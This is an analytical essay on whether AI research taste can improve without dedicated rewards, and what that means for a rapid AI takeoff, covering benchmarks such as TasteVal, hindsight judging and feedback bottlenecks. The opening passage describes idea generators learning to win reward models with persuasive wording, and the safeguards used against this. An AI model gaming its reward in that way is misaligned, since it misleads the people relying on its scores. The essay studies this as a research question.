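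The same might have happened to the *TIGER* generators without extra protection. Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording earned nothing. A separate quality judge deducted points for faults such as misdescribing or repackaging earlier work. They tested these protections on the generator trained to produce ideas that GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their three AI raters, would rate highly. Terra preferred the full version's ideas to those of a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, but to those of a version with the judge and no reward model trained on 2,000 of Terra's ratings in only 51 of 76. The general quality check therefore affected Terra's preferences more than the reward model did.

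When Lin and colleagues trained a generator against forecasts of experiment results, regular new experiments exposed the forecaster's mistakes. A judge trained on citations can't be corrected as quickly, because an AI-written idea has no citations until people carry it out, publish it and wait for others to cite it.

Expert ratings are much faster. At the price of the *TASTE* ratings, 300 new comparisons would cost about $35,000, which a large laboratory could afford many times during a training run. But collecting ratings during training would put people back in the training loop, and a generator trained long enough on their verdicts could learn to impress them without having better ideas.

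## The case that taste improves without a reward of its own

Research taste may improve without a reward of its own, although every method so far provides one, whether from experiments, citations or expert ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points to other skills that once seemed hard to pin down, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Models failed at them for a time and then became good at them. Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability" of this kind.

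If so, a laboratory that keeps improving its models' general reasoning and training them to carry out long tasks would get taste as a by-product, without having to work out how to score a research decision. Anthropic isn't sure of this. It also considers a future in which more compute and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher, though it thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

### How training on other tasks could teach taste

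Suppose a model practises fixing software bugs and is rewarded only if the final program passes its tests. The model has limited time and usually fails if it spends most of it on an unlikely explanation. Over thousands of bugs, training reinforces the habits of trying quick, informative checks first, keeping track of what has been ruled out and dropping an approach that isn't working. A researcher needs the same habits to choose experiments, and the model would have learned them without being rewarded for choosing experiments well.

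Some evidence suggests that habits transfer in this way. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored higher on a software engineering benchmark after it was trained on 363 long tasks, each requiring several software tools. None of the tasks involved software engineering. After training, the model was better at forming a goal, sticking to it and checking its own work. The paper acknowledges that only controlled comparisons could establish what caused the gain, and fixing software is very different from doing research.

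The argument is weaker for problem selection. A bug report comes with a goal, so fixing bugs gives a model no practice in deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only a 15% chance that developers would have to do little or nothing extra to get from the best coder to the best researcher, a step that involves more than problem selection.

### Testing taste separately from coding

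If taste comes with general ability, newer models should have more of it. The most direct test is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026. They wrote eight new research tasks and kept them secret so no model could have read the solutions. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and must finish within 120 elapsed hours.

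The researcher, whether a person or a model, only describes experiments, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carries them out. Two other models keep these roles separate. One rejects any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself, and the other rejects reports in which the coding agent suggests what to try next. The researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

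Using a separate coding agent could put models at a disadvantage, because a researcher who can't see the code may miss something important. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both the research and the coding. It did about as well as it did with a separate coding agent, so splitting the jobs doesn't seem to hide much of a model's taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert had the same coding agent and computing budget as the models. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard because a model's result is an average over six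 attempts per task, while the human result is the best of about three.

### The compute multiplier

A simple comparison of final scores wouldn't show how much compute good taste saves. Jaffe and Sherburn instead take the final score of whichever researcher did worse and ask how long each one needed to reach it. Suppose the expert uses all 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score, and a model first reaches that score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is

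$$\frac{\text{expert's GPU hours to reach the score}}{\text{model's GPU hours to reach the score}} = \frac{40}{20} = 2$$

If the model instead finished its 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after ten, its multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25. Each researcher has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of two means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half as many chips.

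The comparison cannot distinguish between models far from the expert's level. Every model that scores below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, and a model that beats the expert's final score gets no credit for the size of its lead. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multiples of the expert. The conversion adds some uncertainty because the ratio between two of these reference points can vary ninefold across tasks.

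| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, and in the standard set-up it is the only model whose interval lies entirely above the expert's level. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same when that task is excluded for everyone. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

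Progress has also become faster. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's multiplier, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models together. (They also put the faster rate into two forecasting models, where it makes a rapid takeoff more likely.)

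Final scores show no such acceleration. They have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the apparent change in December 2025 is small enough to be due to chance. Between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by 78%, while the final score rose by only about 3%.

A likely reason is that research on a fixed task has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a small improvement in the result doubles the multiplier. When models were far below the experts, the same improvement would have changed it much less. The models' judgment may therefore have improved more steadily than the three-month doubling suggests, though the compute savings are still real and matter to a laboratory short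 of chips.

### What more thinking adds

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much Opus 5.0 could think between experiments, which helps show what kind of ability they are measuring. The model's multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest.

They then stopped the model from waiting idly for results. Unless the current experiment had finished, the model first had to write at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the highest ordinary setting, at 53% more total cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit. The model read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

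This is some of the best evidence for the by-product view. The model's weights were identical at every setting, so none of the improvement came from extra training in taste. Much of experimental taste may just be careful thinking about the next experiment, and a model that reasons well can do more of that when given more time.

Better reasoning has improved forecasts more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the earlier results. They measured error in units of the typical change between successive scores. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.608, and randomness in training prevents the error from falling below 0.211. Models' errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and models have now closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues,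 they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

Direct training seems to be much quicker. Lee and colleagues needed about four hours to make a small model far better at choosing between two programs. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but a laboratory that wanted better forecasts would probably train for them directly rather than wait for them to improve as a by-product.

Withholding the metric roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier and reduced the older Opus 4.5's by a similar share (60%). Neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantages the models because the experts always knew the metric. But if both models did lose a similar share, taste may be improving about as fast without a stated metric as with one, though from a lower level.

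### No inventions

Nearly all the progress came from using known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and sort 540 submissions from 18 AI models into four classes:

- tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
- composed: a new combination of published parts
- modified: at least one published part with a changed structure
- invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature

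None of the 540 experiments counted as invented, and neither did any of roughly 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including ones that failed. The better runs contained more combinations and modifications, but modifications were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

None of the human experts' submissions were invented (20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so the models' submissions don't show that models can't have new ideas. Forty GPU hours on a well-defined task may not call for invention, whoever the researcher is. But on a test that does call for it, Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that recent models reached at most 15% of the gain from a training method that human researchers had invented and the models had never seen.

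### Judging decisions with hindsight

Much of a researcher's daily work has no score, unlike the tasks in TasteVal. To study this work, Anthropic built a test in four steps, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic used 129 such moments.
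2. Show a model only the work up to that moment, and ask what it would do next.
3. Show a separate Claude model how the session eventually turned out.
4. Have this second model judge whether the researcher or the first model had the better next step.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

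Neither number means that the model has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice could be improved, and it warns that the comparison isn't like for like. Suppose, for example, that each crash has two possible causes, and the researcher always investigates the likelier one first, which is right 60% of the time. The test would include only the 40% of sessions where the researcher was wrong. Choosing by coin flip would beat the researcher in half of those. Over all the sessions, though, the coin would be right 50% of the time and the researcher 60%.

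A judge that is given the outcome may also mark down a sensible choice that turned out badly through bad luck. It also has to predict where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody tried it.

Anthropic partly checked for these biases with another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in these cases. If that rate also holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would beat the researcher's decisions most of the time only if more than two thirds of those decisions were of the weaker kind.

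The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, but the rise is probably real. However, the test includes only moments where the researcher went wrong, so newer models might do better simply by disagreeing with the researcher's likely choice more often. Separate results for each model on the 127 strong moments would help rule this out, but Anthropic gives only one approximate figure for all the models. The judge might also favour newer Claude models because their reasoning is more like its own.

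Hindsight would work better as a reward than it does in this comparison. Good decisions lead to good outcomes more often than bad ones do, so bad luck should mostly average out over a large and fair sample of sessions. A laboratory could have a model judge thousands of past decisions in hindsight and train another model on those judgments, without asking anyone to rate the decisions. Anthropic doesn't describe doing this. If a laboratory did, its models would be rewarded specifically for taste, and their scores on a test like TasteVal would rise just as they would if taste were a by-product.

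### Whether the gains are a by-product

Jaffe and Sherburn raise the by-product explanation only as a possibility. They write that laboratories "may not yet be optimizing directly for experimental taste", in which case progress could speed up further once they start. This is a guess about what companies do in private, and TasteVal does not test it.

The trend partly fits the explanation, because the compute multiplier rises with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. But this correlation would also appear if laboratories trained taste directly, because newer models tend to get more training of every kind.

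Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6. Such a sudden change would be surprising if taste improved only as a by-product of general ability. Laboratories may have started training on research tasks around then. Diminishing returns could also explain the change, since they would make the multiplier rise faster as models approached the experts' level. Final scores show no clear jump, which makes diminishing returns somewhat more likely but doesn't rule out a change in training.

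Results from another field are better evidence that taste improves as a by-product of other training, because AI companies have less reason to train models specifically for that field. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model first received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Graders, some doctoral students and some AI models, then compared the proposals with shortened versions of Snyder's published work without knowing which was which.

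GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models since January 2026 beat them more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, where events happen to separate similar groups in a way that reveals a cause. The comparison favors the models, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and he had to find the data and carry out the study, while the models only had to describe one. Even so, models seem to have become much better at designing research in political science around the same time as in AI.

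The models did not become as good at choosing questions. The graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's, though the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in their field is a clear enough target for a model.

Results on tests of judgment about AI research are similarly uneven. Opus 5 slightly outperformed the best experts on average in TasteVal. But in the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of AI agents, were close to chance at picking the safety proposals that researchers preferred. The benchmark is small and could miss a modest improvement, but the models are clearly still below the researchers' level on it despite their general ability.

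*IdeaTaste* found no benefit from newer models either. Six models proposed research based on the literature up to 2025. Their ideas covered only 18% as much of the research published in 2026 as human papers covered of one another. The models trained before 2026 covered more than the later ones, even though the later ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers. The six include small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which weakens this evidence. Proposing something that nobody else published also isn't necessarily poor taste.

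The by-product view may therefore be right about tasks with a score but wrong, or at least premature, about the rest. The usual explanation for such a gap, given in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, is that training with checkable rewards mostly helps where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt likewise expected very rapid progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. TasteVal's tasks are also easy to check, usually taking less than ten minutes to score, so training on other checkable tasks is probably good preparation for them.

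### Human judgment in general training

Outsiders can't tell how much of any gain in taste is a by-product of other training, because the leading laboratories don't publish everything their models train on. A laboratory could be rewarding models for measured results on thousands of research tasks. It could also be paying researchers to rate proposals, or training models on records of researchers' daily work. Anthropic, for instance, counts a coding session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. It presents this as a way to track progress, but a laboratory could use the same label as a reward. The model would then be learning from researchers' judgments about when its work had gone wrong, even though none of them had explicitly rated it.

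General training also includes human judgment. When people compare a model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, some of the questions are about what to investigate next. A rater who prefers the answer that begins with a test that takes little time or compute is teaching the model a little research taste, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Taste could therefore improve without a separate reward and still depend on people. To show that the improvement doesn't depend on these ratings, a developer would have to train a model without them and find that its taste improved just as much.

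## The case that feedback will remain the limit

Models can improve their research taste only if they get feedback on research decisions, and some sceptics think there will be too little feedback for a fast takeoff. These sceptics disagree about what would run short.

| What runs short | Why | What would ease the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | Taste goes out of date as a field advances | More chips, or models that learn more from each experiment |
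| Experts' time | Specialists have to build or check the training tasks | More specialists, or AI that can do their part |
| Contact with the outside world | Nobody knows what customers or opponents will do until someone tries | Wider use of AI in the economy |

Human judgment would be the limit only if experts' time were scarce. A laboratory that needed more experiments could buy more chips, and one that needed more contact with the outside world would need customers more than expert raters.

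### Taste as experience that goes out of date

The argument that a shortage of experiments will limit AI research taste starts from how people acquire taste. Researchers with good taste have a feel for which experiments will be informative, which they get mostly by running experiments or learning about other people's. Someone who has never worked with a certain material has no instinct for which tests would reveal the most about it, however clever they are. Some general habits, such as planning the next step carefully, carry over between fields, but even excellent researchers usually need time in a new field before they contribute much.

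Taste also loses value as the field changes. Suppose a researcher has learned from years of experiments that a certain setting should be small. If everyone then adopts a training algorithm that works best when the setting is large, the researcher's instinct becomes a handicap. The statistical method in Wang and colleagues' study failed in a similar way when it recommended a Muon variant for Nanochat because such variants had helped elsewhere.

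A commenter on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a post by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, argues that an AI could quickly learn the taste in existing text and in interviews with researchers, but would then need to learn from new experiments, either its own or someone else's. The commenter is unsure how far the AI would get before needing new experiments, but guesses that it would fall short of the frontier.

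Thinking longer could partly make up for weak taste, but probably with steeply diminishing returns. In TasteVal, more reasoning clearly helped Opus 5.0 only up to its highest ordinary setting. The other options are to run more experiments or learn more from each one.

A simple model shows how these two differ. Let taste *T* be the progress a laboratory makes per experiment, and let it run *E* experiments a month, so that its monthly progress is *TE*. Suppose each experiment adds an amount *s* to its taste, and each unit of progress makes a fraction *d* of that taste obsolete. Then

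$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sE - dT \times TE$$

and taste stops improving when the gains equal the losses, at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{s}{d}}$$

The level at which a laboratory's taste settles does not depend on how many experiments it runs. If it doubles the number, it will eventually progress twice as fast, but faster progress will also make old lessons obsolete sooner. To double its taste, it would have to learn four times as much from each experiment or find lessons that last four times as long. The commenter similarly concludes that the pace of research depends mainly on how many experiments researchers run and how much taste they gain from each.

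Real taste isn't a single number, but the model shows that a taste-only singularity would require better taste to keep leading to better learning algorithms, so that *s* kept rising. Otherwise, taste would level off however many copies of the AI were working.

This argument does not involve human ratings. If it is right, a laboratory could do without human judges and still have to wait for experimental results.

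There is little evidence on how quickly taste goes out of date. Gong and colleagues' model judged recent management articles less accurately when it was trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020, but Tong and colleagues' citation judge did as well on papers published just after its training data ended as on earlier ones. Taste may therefore last for a year but fade over five, at least when a field changes at its usual pace, and a fast takeoff would fit several years of change into months.

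Updating a model's taste may not take many new experiments, though. When Lin and colleagues' forecaster overrated a change to Nanochat, one batch of fresh experiments corrected it. That error grew because another model learned to exploit it, but fresh experiments would also be the remedy for errors that arise because the field has moved on.

### What copies of an AI could learn together

Davidson replies to the commenter that AI systems can pool their experience. Suppose it takes 1,000 experiments to advance a field by one step. A human expert might observe ten of them closely, while an AI could learn from all 1,000, because the results from all its copies can go into the same training data. He expects AI to gather more frontier experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime.

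The commenter accepts most of this but notes that people also pool experience through papers and conversations, though they lose some of it in the process. The advantage over a good research group would therefore be less than a hundredfold.

Whether a hundredfold advantage would be enough depends on sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. If models needed anything like that much more experience than people to learn research taste, a hundredfold advantage wouldn't help them much.

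The comparison is probably too harsh, because most of those tokens teach language and general knowledge, which a model has to learn only once. Lee and colleagues trained a good forecaster with only 5,000 pairs of programs, and Wang and colleagues improved predictions just by putting past results in the prompt. But Patel points out that models still need a great deal of data for each additional skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language with far less teaching.

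Larger models learn more from the same data, but size alone can't close the gap. Patel bases this on a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its training tokens *D*:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the Chinchilla study's exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a compute-optimal model's loss has a parameter term about 0.82 times as large as its data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It could therefore train on about $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data, which is a small reduction compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

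Any large improvement would therefore have to come from better learning algorithms, and how much these have contributed to past gains in efficiency is disputed. Reed (whose argument comes below) thinks better data explains most of those gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that better data may explain a large part of them, but expects AI researchers to find much more efficient algorithms during a takeoff. Human brains show that such algorithms are possible, and models already learn far more efficiently from their prompts than from training.

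Forethought also argues that a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a trained model doesn't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. An AI could develop a learning algorithm on some computer tasks, test it on very different ones and keep the versions that work on both kinds. This is a good reply to the worry that experience in one field helps little in another, provided that AI can find such an algorithm before its taste becomes outdated.

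### Why AI research may be an exception

Chemistry experiments need equipment, materials and people or robots to handle them, but experiments in AI research are programs, so an AI can design one, run it and read the result within a data centre. Davidson asks the commenter whether experience of AI research might be enough for a runaway acceleration. The commenter partly agrees, and thinks software is one of the few fields where AI might surpass the best human taste within a year.

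Forethought argues that if a model is bad at some part of AI research, its developer can watch it fail at the real task and build training exercises to correct the weakness. A reply on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggests rewarding models when their research ideas improve performance, at least at small scale. Si and colleagues' system already does a simple version of this.

AI experiments run inside a computer, but they still use chips, and experiments on the largest models can take weeks. The commenter's limit would therefore be looser in AI research than in chemistry, but it would still exist.

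Forethought accepts that research taste goes out of date, and calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax". Models learned about the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. If an AI invents a replacement, no similar body of material will exist. The AI could then fall behind human researchers in working with its own invention, even if it matched them on the methods it inherited. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because current models need to see a concept used in many different settings. The AI's developer would have to generate those examples or improve the learning algorithms.

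Human researchers also have to gain experience with each new technique. Forethought expects this to eventually be easier for AI, because thousands of copies could practise with the technique at once.

Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow a takeoff, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes 1.5 months. The second step is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

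This works if the handicap is the same at every step, which isn't obvious. In Davidson's example, AI can learn from the 1,000 experiments that go into each advance. If its taste became ten times better, an advance would take only 100 experiments, so AI would have a tenth as many results from which to learn the new methods. Well-chosen experiments may teach more than badly chosen ones, which would offset some of the loss, but the handicap would still grow at every step as taste improved, unless models also learned more from each experiment.

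Forethought thinks models will match human sample efficiency only late in a takeoff. A commenter on its essay suspects that the takeoff may not be able to accelerate before then, because keeping taste up to date as research advances requires efficient learning. Neither Forethought nor the commenter has data that could settle this.

### Reed's argument about practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) starts from a different observation, that AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practise. Its argument has five steps.

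1. People and machines master most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI developers have no suitable material for their models to practise on. The web is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing so.
3. Better sample efficiency can't help where there is no data to learn from.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. A laboratory can't check a simulation of a task it doesn't understand, and some of the necessary information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody makes them an offer.
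5. Models will therefore get most of this practice only when people use them throughout the economy.

Reed's example of the second step is Dominion, a popular board game. Claude has read plenty of strategy advice for it and can write persuasive advice itself, but it isn't very good at playing. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is different because the text a programmer writes is the work itself.

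The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed expects an isolated laboratory to keep raising its models' scores on its own tests without making the models much better at anything outside those tests. The whole laboratory would be gaming a proxy, and its staff might not notice. He points out that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half the submissions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

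The argument is persuasive for many jobs, but its first step may be too strong. Training on office work apparently made one model better at software engineering, and Faraday improved at replicating research in sciences it hadn't trained on. Reed admits he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

### What Reed's argument implies for research taste

Reed's essay is about superintelligence in every field. He doubts that AI systems confined to a data centre would cure Alzheimer's disease, design better military drones or learn to run a large company, even after they had automated AI research. His argument leaves open whether they could acquire excellent taste in AI research itself, which is all the early part of a takeoff requires.

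The argument is much weaker for experimental taste. A laboratory has its own code, experiments and results, so its models can practise the real task. Reed exempts coding for a similar reason, and notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

Problem selection is harder to exempt from the need for outside feedback. Reed thinks AI researchers need important problems with clear measures of progress, and that laboratories will run out of good targets unless they keep finding problems in the outside world. For example, a laboratory might choose between improving a model's training data and giving it a memory of earlier conversations. Experiments can show how well each project works, but its value depends partly on what people want to do with the model. People's reactions to using the model would be feedback from consequences, like the report from the person who eats the cake in Silver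 and Sutton's example, so the laboratory would depend on people without needing expert judges.

During an AI takeoff, a laboratory might care only about speeding up its own research. It could then choose problems by whether solving them sped up its later work, which it could observe internally. This reward would arrive slowly and be hard to trace to one decision, but it wouldn't require feedback from the outside world.

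Reed has since extended his argument to AI research, telling the news site Transformer that the need for data would slow its automation too. The article, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, lists research taste among the skills that take real-world experience to learn, along with running computing clusters and making chips. Some of the necessary data is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would be slow. He also suspects that many such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

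A laboratory with enough chips can run studies that nobody has run, but it needs people's cooperation to get the knowledge in their heads. The TSMC example also matters less for a software-driven takeoff, because Forethought assumes that AI systems would improve algorithms on roughly the chips they already had.

### Where experts really are the limit

Today's training methods depend heavily on experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs specialists in attacking models, and there are few top specialists to hire. He warned that working too fast produces "slop". Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, marking criteria and explanations of their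 reasoning.

Forethought, which gives the most detailed reply to the sceptics, accepts much of their case for the period before takeoff. It agrees that data shortages could matter for taste, noting that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that shows good research taste. If models keep generalising poorly from reinforcement learning, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of AI research. Forethought says this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, although it expects data shortages to cause little trouble afterwards.

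Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of the research for which there is little data, even when AI systems working alone could match a company's human researchers. Without people, the AI systems would have to compensate with constant testing and much more thinking.

Experts become less useful as teachers once AI surpasses them, because a researcher can show a model how to design an experiment only as well as that researcher can do it. Forethought expects AI to produce better examples by thinking for much longer than usual, and experts can still set problems whose solutions they can check but not find themselves. Setting such problems works well for software with clear tests but less well for research proposals. Baig and colleagues found that even careful researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better.

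### What each side would have to show

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about runaway progress rests on shaky data and assumptions. These arguments about feedback do too, but laboratories could test several of them.

To show that experiments are the limit, sceptics could train a forecaster only on results from before a major new technique, then test it on experiments that use the technique. They would measure how many new results it needs to recover its accuracy. Keeping taste up to date would cost little if a few dozen small experiments were enough, but if it took thousands of large ones, progress would depend heavily on the supply of chips.

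Reed would have to show that training against a laboratory's own tests widens the gap between its models' scores on those tests and their performance elsewhere. For experimental taste, the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because newer models have also improved on Jaffe and Sherburn's secret research tasks. But the laboratories that built those models had millions of users and could see what other researchers published, so they weren't isolated.

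Forethought's side would have to show that models can learn more from the same data, since gains from better data don't reduce the need for it. A laboratory could test this by freezing its training data, letting AI researchers improve only the learning algorithm, and measuring how many examples the resulting models need to learn an unfamiliar research field. For taste to keep improving through a takeoff, that number would have to fall fast enough to make up for old lessons going out of date.

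## How far delay, noise and cost weaken outcome rewards

Rewarding research decisions by whether the next model turns out more capable would come closest to what forecasters care about, but it would reveal very little about any one decision. Suppose a laboratory finishes four large training runs a year, and each depends on 50 decisions whose effects are independent, similar in size and simply add up. The correlation between the effect of one decision and the improvement in the whole model is then

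$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.14$$

If two finished models differ in all 50 decisions and the effects of those decisions follow bell curves, the model with the better version of a particular decision is better overall only about 55% of the time. Four runs a year provide just two separate comparisons like this.

The 55% also rests on the assumption that capability tests are perfect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that performance improves predictably with scale on as few as 39% of the tasks used to test language models. The reward would also arrive late. If the finished model is tested six months after a decision, the laboratory may already be working on a different design.

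The laboratory could isolate each decision by retraining the model without it, but that would take 50 more large runs. Laboratories instead test most ideas on a smaller scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, including experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models they never release. A laboratory can therefore collect outcome rewards in quantity only from small experiments.

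### What one noisy result is worth

Suppose idea A really is better than idea B by an amount δ, and repeated runs of the same idea vary with a standard deviation of σ. If a laboratory runs each idea *n* times, the chance that A has the higher average is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A is better by half a standard deviation, one run of each idea ranks them correctly about 64% of the time.

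| True gap, in standard deviations | Correct after one run of each | Runs of each for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 22 |
| 1 | 76% | 6 |
| 2 | 92% | 2 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. This probably makes labels less reliable as a field matures, because researchers tend to find the large improvements first.

If each run uses the 40 GPU hours that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for a whole attempt at one of their tasks, it costs $100 at their prices. A label based on one run of each idea then costs $200, as much as about 1.7 hours of an expert's time. A label that is 95% reliable when the two ideas differ by half a standard deviation takes 44 runs in total and costs $4,400, or 37 expert hours.

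A researcher choosing between A and B might spend that much if the choice matters enough, but spending it to train a model would usually be a waste.

### Why training can use weak labels

A model in training learns patterns that recur across many pairs of ideas, so the label on any one pair doesn't need to be reliable. A run on a new pair therefore provides more information about a pattern than another run on an old pair. With $440,000, a laboratory could buy 100 labels that are 95% reliable, or 2,200 labels on different pairs that are 64% reliable. Suppose a rule of thumb, such as preferring cleaner data to more data, picks the better idea in 55% of pairs. A majority of the 100 labels would support the rule about 82% of the time, compared with about 90% for the 2,200 labels.

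Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive a related result for GRPO. If an error reverses the scores of a whole group of attempts with probability *p*, the average adjusted score is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

where *A* is the correct one. With labels that are right 64% of the time, *p* is 0.36, so the learning signal is 28% as strong but still points in the right direction.

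In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters was trained to write short Python programs, with some test results reversed at random. Its average score on other problems stayed within one percentage point of the score from noise-free training at error rates up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The real losses could be somewhat larger, because each setting was repeated only a few times. At an error rate of 36%, a laboratory should expect to need more training than it would with clean labels.

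Given enough training, the final result may be the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO mathematically and find that everything depends on

$$J = \text{share of good answers rewarded} - \text{share of bad answers rewarded}$$

Training improves the model if *J* is above zero and makes it worse if *J* is below zero. Above zero, noise mainly affects how fast the model improves. Experiments on Python problems showed the predicted switch at zero. A label that is right 64% of the time for good and bad ideas alike has a *J* of 0.28.

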